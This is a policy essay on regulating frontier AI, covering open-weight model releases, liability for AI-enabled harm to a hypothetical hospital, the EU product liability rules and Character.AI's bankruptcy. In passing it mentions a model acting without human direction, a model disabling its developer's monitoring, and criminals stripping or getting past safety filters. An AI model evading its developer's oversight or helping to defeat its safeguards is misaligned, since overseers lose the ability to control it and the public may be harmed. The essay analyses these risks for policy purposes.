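Anthropic's framework deals with part of the problem by requiring developers to include substantially riskier internal models in the risk reports they publish at least every six months. Six months is a long gap when AI is helping to build its successors. The framework also copies most of California's definition of a reportable incident, including the deception clause that left it unclear whether the Hugging Face break-in was reportable.

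The simplest fix is to move the check from public release to the first serious internal use, as California's AB 1 would. The developer could still train the model and test it in isolation, but its staff couldn't give the model access to the company's systems until somebody had looked at the test results.

### What can a regulator do about open-weight models?

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* reports that even sceptics rated it about equal to the best public models of early 2026. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had built K3 by distillation, training it on answers from Anthropic's Fable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions, but neither official could withdraw the model once its weights were public.

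Approval before release matters most for open-weight models, but it is also hardest to impose on them because a foreign developer can ignore it. A Chinese technology bulletin reported in August that the White House had said Chinese open-weight models didn't have to go through American safety tests. American developers could reasonably complain that officials held up GPT-5.6 while anyone could download K3.

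After release, a regulator can still fine a developer within its reach, forbid it to publish the next version and ask hosting sites to remove the files. It can also pursue people who modify the model, but EU law does this badly. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) notes that under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider once the modification uses roughly a third of the original training computation. For Llama 3.1 that is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. Yet $200 was enough to strip the safety filters from one of Meta's models. At $2 an hour for each chip, that buys about 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly 1/90,000 of the Llama 3.1 threshold.

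Companies that run open models for paying customers are a better target. Running the 810-gigabyte Llama model takes at least eleven chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Most people would rent those from a cloud company, which can watch for abuse and close accounts. The International Center for Law & Economics, which opposes broad export controls, thinks firms providing access are often best placed to stop misuse. But a model compressed to a quarter of that size needs only three chips, which a criminal group could buy.

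A government could also ban its companies from using foreign models. A July issue of the same bulletin reported that the Trump administration was planning limits on American companies' use of Chinese open models. Such a ban would hurt law-abiding businesses and do very little to stop criminals from using the models.

The remaining option is preparation, and the time for it is short. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed ones. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

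Suppose a closed model that is unusually good at hacking is ready for release on 1 January, and an open-weight model can match it by mid-July. If the closed model goes on sale at once, defenders have more than six months to use it to find and fix weaknesses in their software. A 90-day review would cut that to three and a half months. For abilities where the gap is only three months, the same review would use up nearly all of it. A regulator should therefore let hospitals, banks and software companies use the model for defence during the review, as Anthropic did when it gave Mythos to selected organisations.

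Delaying a model's release could help if open developers depend on copying closed models, since they can't query an unreleased model. It is hard to judge from K3 whether they do. Fable had been available for only about three weeks in total when K3 came out, so Moonshot either copied it very quickly or did most of the work without it.

The gap also helps governments forecast what downloadable models will be able to do. If tests show that a closed model can guide a beginner through making a virus, officials should expect a downloadable model to do the same within months. They can use that time to tighten checks on companies that sell synthetic DNA and to stockpile protective equipment, though some larger defences, such as disease surveillance, take years to build.

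## Can liability for harm make developers careful enough?

Under liability, a developer chooses its own precautions without needing prior approval for its model, and pays damages if those precautions fail and someone gets hurt. This can work well when the developer can afford the damages and the victims can show who harmed them. It works badly for catastrophes, because the damages could exceed the value of everything a developer owns, and the proposed fixes solve only part of that problem.

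### What would the victims of a hospital attack have to prove?

Suppose a criminal gets past a model's filters and uses the model to break into a large hospital's computers. The hospital closes for a week and loses $150 million. Several patients die because their ambulances have to drive further. The police can't find the criminal, so the hospital and the family of one of those patients sue the model's developer.

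The family's most likely claim is negligence. They must show that the developer had a duty to protect people like the patient, that it took less care than a reasonable developer would have, and that this caused the death in a way it could have foreseen.

The duty is uncertain because courts don't usually hold one person responsible for another's crimes, though they are more willing to if the defendant's own conduct created the danger. The hospital has an extra difficulty because it lost only money, and American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases.

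To prove carelessness, the family needs a standard of care, and the industry has no settled standard for filters. A safety framework published by the developer would help. If the developer promised to test whether its model would help with cyberattacks and then didn't, that is probably the family's best evidence.

The developer will dispute causation by arguing that the criminal could have used a different model, much as Anthropic argued when it defended Fable 5. If a free open-weight model would have helped the criminal just as much, the family may lose even though the developer was careless.

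The developer may also argue that it couldn't have foreseen the crime, which is hard to believe if its own staff test for this kind of attack. But a developer that tested and found a problem could look worse in court than one that never checked. Judges can avoid rewarding ignorance by treating a failure to test as careless in itself.

The claim gets harder if the criminal used another company's product built on the model. Reed and colleagues point out that developers know a model's weaknesses but not how people will use it, while the businesses that adapt it know more about its use and less about its weaknesses. Each defendant can therefore say that the other had the knowledge it lacked.

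If the model had attacked the hospital without human direction, there would be no criminal to blame. Since January 2026, California has barred developers from arguing in their defense that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the system did.

Under strict liability, a developer has to pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) notes that courts reserve this rule mainly for especially dangerous activities, like using explosives. American judges typically ask whether an activity is uncommon and whether it remains highly dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care. Selling access to a chatbot would probably fail both tests. Running an unreleased model with its hacking filters switched off, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face break-in, is a much better candidate for strict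 liability.

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for injuries caused by a defect in its product, even if the victim didn't buy it. Many American courts judge a design by asking whether a safer one was available at reasonable cost. That is close to asking whether the manufacturer took enough care, although product liability is often described as strict. The family would need to identify a filter that would have stopped the criminal without ruining the model. The developer would reply that a stricter filter also refuses more harmless requests, as Anthropic's new filter for Fable did, and that hospitals' own security staff need those answers.

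| Rule | What the family must prove | Where the claim may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A duty of care, carelessness, causation and foreseeable harm | There is no agreed standard of care, or another model would have helped the criminal just as much |
| Strict liability | The activity was abnormally dangerous and caused the death | A court may find the activity too ordinary |
| Product liability | The model is a product, it had a defect, and the defect caused the death | A court may treat the model's answers as information, or find that no safer design was practical |

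### Is a model a product?

American product law developed around physical objects, and courts have been reluctant to extend it to ideas. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who had needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, because it held that the information in a book isn't a product. Developers can argue that their models' answers are like the information in that encyclopedia.

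The best-known ruling on a chatbot went partly the other way. Character.AI runs an app on which people talk to invented characters. A mother in Florida sued the company after her 14-year-old son, who had used the app heavily, died by suicide in 2024. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge, allowed most of the case to go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined, at that early stage, to accept the company's argument that the constitution protected the chatbot's words as speech.

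In the hospital case, the weak filter looks like a matter of design and the hacking instructions look more like information, so the family's lawyers would concentrate on the filter. But Conway's ruling doesn't bind other courts, and no jury decided whether the app in that case was defective, because the company settled with the family through mediation, according to NewsRadio WFLA's *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy, Disney To Buy Assets For $20 Million* (2026).

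OpenAI faces similar claims. The parents of a 16-year-old sued it in August 2025 over their son's suicide, and seven more suits followed that November, four of them about deaths. The plaintiffs allege negligence and defective design. OpenAI responded to the parents' suit that their son had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms, and that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. As in the hospital case, the defence relies on a person's own decision coming between the model and the death. That defence is weaker if the company had months of conversations in which to notice the danger.

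Two bills introduced in Congress in 2025 would change developers' liability in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue in federal court over defective designs or missing warnings. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from many claims over mistakes that professionals such as doctors make with AI, if the developers publish technical details about their models. The RISE Act wouldn't protect the developer in the hospital case, because the criminal wasn't a professional serving a client. Either bill will have to be reintroduced if it hasn't passed by the time the new Congress meets in January.

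Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that liability provisions were dropped from California's SB 53 and that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the law. Victims in California still have to rely on general negligence and product liability law.

### What does the EU's new directive change?

The EU's new Product Liability Directive settles that software, including AI, is a product. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Models already on sale by then stay under the 1985 rules unless their developers later modify them substantially.

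The patient's family would still have to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link. But a court could order the developer to disclose evidence, and could presume a defect if the developer refused. The court could also presume a defect if the model broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, so a breach of the AI Act might help the family. If the model was defective, the developer couldn't reduce its liability by showing that a criminal had contributed to the damage.

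The developer's best defence would be that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence suits frontier models unusually well, because their abilities often surprise the people who make them. It wouldn't excuse a weakness that competent testers already knew how to find.

The directive does not cover free, open-source software that its maker supplies outside any commercial activity. This clearly exempts volunteers, but it is less clear how courts will treat a company that gives away a model's weights to attract customers for its other services.

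The hospital also could not claim under the directive, which covers only individuals, and only for injury, damage to private property or loss of private data. To recover its $150 million, the hospital would have to sue for negligence under national law, which differs across the 27 member states.

The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make that kind of suit easier. If a claimant showed that a company was at fault, a court could in some cases have presumed that the fault caused what the AI system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Axel Voss, who was steering the proposal through the Parliament, objected. The withdrawal matters most for businesses and public bodies, which now have the weakest position in a case like the hospital's.

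### Why would having to pay make a developer careful?

A developer usually knows more than anyone else about what its model can do and what each safeguard would cost. If the developer has to pay for the harm it causes, it has a reason to use that knowledge, and no official needs to work out the right precautions.

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, expresses this with a simple model. Let *x* be what the developer spends on care, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and *h* the harm. The total cost to society is then

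*x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*

Under strict liability, the developer pays for both its precautions and the harm it causes, so its cheapest choice is also the best one for society. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack on a hospital would cause $200 million of harm in total and the developer can choose between three levels of protection.

| Protection | Cost | Chance of an attack | Expected harm | Total |
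|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | $0 | 10% | $20 million | $20 million |
| Basic filter | $5 million | 4% | $8 million | $13 million |
| Strong filter | $12 million | 2% | $4 million | $16 million |

The developer chooses the basic filter because the strong filter would cost another $7 million and prevent only $4 million of expected harm. So liability makes a company take the precautions that are worth their cost, but not make its model as safe as possible.

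Under a negligence rule, the developer makes the same choice if the court sets its standard at the basic filter. The developer pays $5 million for the filter and owes no damages if an attack happens anyway. But the court has to know enough to set that standard, whereas under strict liability it only has to measure the harm. This is a good argument for strict liability in a field where judges have little to compare a developer with. Companies that can't predict what a court will call reasonable may also become too cautious, for example by making their models refuse harmless requests.

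Negligence also gives the developer too little reason to ask whether releasing the model is worthwhile at all, because the remaining $8 million of expected harm falls on patients and hospitals. Shavell gives research and development as an example of a decision that courts would find hard to include in a standard of care. A judge can ask whether a filter was good enough, but will rarely ask whether a company should have trained such a powerful model. Strict liability gives the company a reason to ask that question itself, because it has to pay for the remaining harm too.

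Liability also matters more for strangers than for customers. Shavell's longer survey, also called *Liability for Accidents* (2005), explains that customers who understand a product's risks will pay less for a dangerous one, which already gives the seller some reason to be careful. Patients in a hospital that someone attacks using an AI model have no such influence on the model's developer.

The chatbot suits provide some evidence that companies respond to litigation. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the parents sued. In October, Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. No legislature had ordered either change, but regulators and journalists were pressing both companies at the time, so the changes can't be attributed to the suits alone.

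### When does regulation do better?

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares liability with regulation on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each method costs to run. Shavell concludes that liability suits ordinary accidents, while serious hazards to health or the environment need direct rules.

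Frontier AI developers usually know more about the risks of their systems than the government does, which is a reason to rely on liability. But sometimes the government knows more. An intelligence agency may know which hospitals foreign hackers are planning to attack, and a regulator that receives reports from every developer can spot a pattern that no single company would see.

Some harms never lead to a lawsuit, which is a reason to favour regulation over liability. A hospital harmed by a criminal who used a model may never find out which model it was, because the conversation is on the developer's computers. Many smaller harms aren't worth suing over, and a near miss may leave nobody with a claim. In theory, a court can make up for the missing lawsuits by raising damages in the cases it hears, just as a regulator that catches few offenders can raise its fines. But to set the right amount,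 the court would have to know how many cases never reach it.

It is less clear whether regulation or liability costs less to run. A regulator has to inspect careful companies as well as careless ones, while courts only get involved after an accident. But Shavell cites estimates that lawyers, courts and the time people spend on a case cost a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim.

Inability to pay is the most serious problem for frontier AI. Suppose a developer is worth $100 billion and has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is

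1% × $1 trillion = $10 billion

But the developer can't lose more than it has, so its expected payout is at most

1% × $100 billion = $1 billion

Now suppose that a precaution costing $3 billion would remove the risk completely. It would save society $10 billion but save the developer only $1 billion, so a developer that cares only about money would refuse to take it. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Even perfectly applied strict liability would not solve it, because a court can't take more money than the developer has.

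A regulator could simply require the precaution. It would need to know that the precaution works, but the developer's wealth would be irrelevant.

In this example, the precaution is worth buying only for a developer with at least $300 billion to lose. Google's parent company is worth well over $1 trillion, so it would buy the precaution. The temptation to skip it is therefore greatest for a smaller laboratory, or for a large company that puts its riskiest project into a subsidiary with few assets. If a model killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue, so the threat of liability for that outcome would not deter even the wealthiest company.

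### What happened to the claims against Character.AI?

Claimants against Character.AI have run into the same problem on a much smaller scale. The company, which investors valued at $1 billion in 2023, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 while facing private lawsuits and state investigations. The lawsuits were only part of the reason, since court papers quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) cite high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement".

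Character.AI had more than $50 million of debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. By early December it had found two buyers. Disney would pay $20 million for a licence to some of its technology and certain other assets. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition would take over the app, the brand and the AI models for a bid valued at more than $32 million in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Only $24.7 million of that bid was cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Together the buyers would pay about $45 million in cash, which is less than the debt even before bankruptcy lawyers' fees.

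In an American bankruptcy, most private lawsuits against the company stop automatically. People with injury claims normally join the unsecured creditors, who share whatever is left after the company has paid for the bankruptcy and repaid any lenders who hold collateral. According to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), Character.AI asked the court to let it sell its assets "free and clear" of claims. If the court agrees, a new owner can keep running the chatbot and owe nothing to the families already harmed.

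This seems unfair to the families, but a buyer that might inherit unlimited claims would offer much less, which could leave the families with even less money. A court hearing on the sales was due on 7 and 8 December.

Claimants may still recover something from the company's insurers or from other defendants. Google had hired Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology, and Conway let claims against both companies go ahead. Shavell lists this kind of remedy, in which a party with some control over an insolvent injurer pays in its place. It would give large investors a reason to supervise the laboratories they support, but also a reason to structure their deals so that they have no control.

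Anthropic, one of the leading developers, has enough cash and available credit to pay compensation for a great many individual deaths. The threat of damages should therefore make frontier developers careful to avoid harm on that scale.

### Should near misses cost more?

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed in a 2024 paper to make developers pay for catastrophic risks before any catastrophe happens. When a smaller accident shows that a developer was running a much larger risk, the court would add punitive damages to cover the part of that risk the developer could never pay for if the catastrophe happened. American courts normally award punitive damages only when the defendant acted maliciously or recklessly, but Weil would drop that requirement in these cases. He also wants courts to treat some advanced AI development as abnormally dangerous, so that strict liability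 applies.

Take the developer worth $100 billion. Its possible catastrophe would leave $900 billion unpaid, and 1% of that is $9 billion. Suppose the same flaw also has a 30% chance of causing a hospital attack with $200 million of harm. To recover the missing $9 billion on average, the court would have to award

$9 billion ÷ 30% = $30 billion

in punitive damages after each such attack. The developer now faces an expected cost of about $10 billion, made up of $1 billion for the catastrophe, $9 billion in punitive damages and $60 million in ordinary compensation for the hospital attack. If the $3 billion precaution prevents both kinds of accident, the developer will buy it.

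Weil's proposal has the advantage of working while the company still has money. But the award is 150 times the harm to the hospital and its patients, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation. At nine times, the award would be $1.8 billion. The developer's expected cost would then be only about $1.6 billion, and it would again refuse the precaution. In 2007 the Court added that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people who aren't part of the case. Weil's damages are based on a danger to the whole public, so they would face a serious challenge under both rulings.

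The award also depends heavily on a guess about the chance of catastrophe. The right figure is $3 billion if that chance is 0.1% instead of 1%, and $300 billion, three times what the company owns, if it is 10%. Hinton's range for the risk of extinction is wider than that, and each side would hire experts to defend its preferred number. A legislature could make the sums more predictable by setting a schedule of damages in advance, but they would still rest on a guess.

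Like a heavy fine, the prospect of a $30 billion award gives a developer a strong reason to hide a small accident, so the proposal would work much better alongside compulsory incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. The proposal also depends on there being a victim who can sue. Hugging Face could perhaps sue over the July break-in, but when a model disables its developer's monitoring, nobody outside the developer has lost anything.

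### Could insurers do the checking?

Governments could require developers to buy liability insurance. Victims could then recover more money, and an insurer that had to pay for accidents would want to inspect the developer's precautions. An insurer that can see how careful developers are will charge careless ones more, which gives them a reason to improve. Shavell warns that insurance weakens the incentive to take care when the insurer can't see this, because a developer then pays the same premium however careless it is.

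Nuclear power offers a precedent for compulsory insurance. American reactor operators must carry $500 million of private insurance for each site, and if an accident costs more than that, all of them contribute to a shared fund. The insurance and the fund together provide about $16 billion, and the law limits the industry's liability to roughly that amount. A shared fund gives every operator an interest in its competitors' safety, which would be useful in AI. But the limit means that operators don't have to pay for damage above it, which is the problem the insurance was supposed to solve.

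Insurance also can't fill a gap of $900 billion. Reinsurers, which insure other insurers, had less than $1 trillion of capital in total in 2025, and they need it for hurricanes and earthquakes. If the law made the $100 billion developer buy a policy for another $50 billion, a fair premium for a 1% risk would be $500 million. Together with its own expected payout of $1 billion, that would bring the developer's total cost to $1.5 billion, still half the price of the precaution.

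AI accidents are also unusually hard to insure because many losses could happen at once. A flaw in one model, for example, could help criminals attack hundreds of hospitals in the same week. House fires in different cities are mostly independent, so an insurer can predict roughly how many it will pay for each year. Insurers also have few past AI claims from which to calculate a premium.

Some insurers have asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks from their policies altogether. Brundage and colleagues, including Weil, want governments to decide on these requests quickly. They also suggest requiring frontier developers that sell to the government to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI. This is an easy place to start because a government can put the requirement in its contracts.

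Compulsory insurance against ordinary accidents would be most useful for smaller companies. A start-up like Character.AI is more likely than a leading developer to leave victims unpaid, and a policy of a few hundred million dollars could substantially increase what those victims receive.

### Should passing an audit protect a developer from lawsuits?

In 2025, Dean Ball, who co-wrote the Carnegie paper on regulating companies instead of models, proposed that the government authorise private bodies to certify developers. Developers that chose to be certified would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by people misusing their models. An early version of SB 813, a Californian bill from the same year, would also have let certified developers use their certification as a defence.

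A certificate would appeal to developers because they would know in advance what they had to do. Without one, juries decide what was reasonable after a disaster, when missed warnings look obvious, and courts in fifty states may disagree. The public would gain too if the offer of a certificate persuaded companies to accept inspections that no law requires.

In the hospital case, though, a certified developer would owe the family nothing, even if its filter was weak. It would also have little reason to add a safeguard that the inspectors hadn't asked for. That removes the main advantage of liability, which is making the developer use knowledge that the inspectors lack. Today's audits depend heavily on information that the company supplies, so they are a poor basis for complete protection from liability.

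Under American law, federal approval of a medical product protects its maker from some lawsuits but not others. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that approval by the Food and Drug Administration protects the makers of certain high-risk medical devices from many lawsuits under state law. A year later it held that approval of a drug's label did not protect the manufacturer from a lawsuit by a patient who said the warning was inadequate. A lighter review by a private body shouldn't always replace liability if a thorough review by a public agency doesn't.

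Brundage and colleagues propose a narrower safe harbour, which would protect good-faith safety research and auditing without leaving a "liability gap". A legislature could also exempt a certified developer from punitive damages but still require it to compensate its victims. A court could treat the certificate as evidence of reasonable care, which the family could rebut by showing that the developer had hidden a bad test result from the inspectors.
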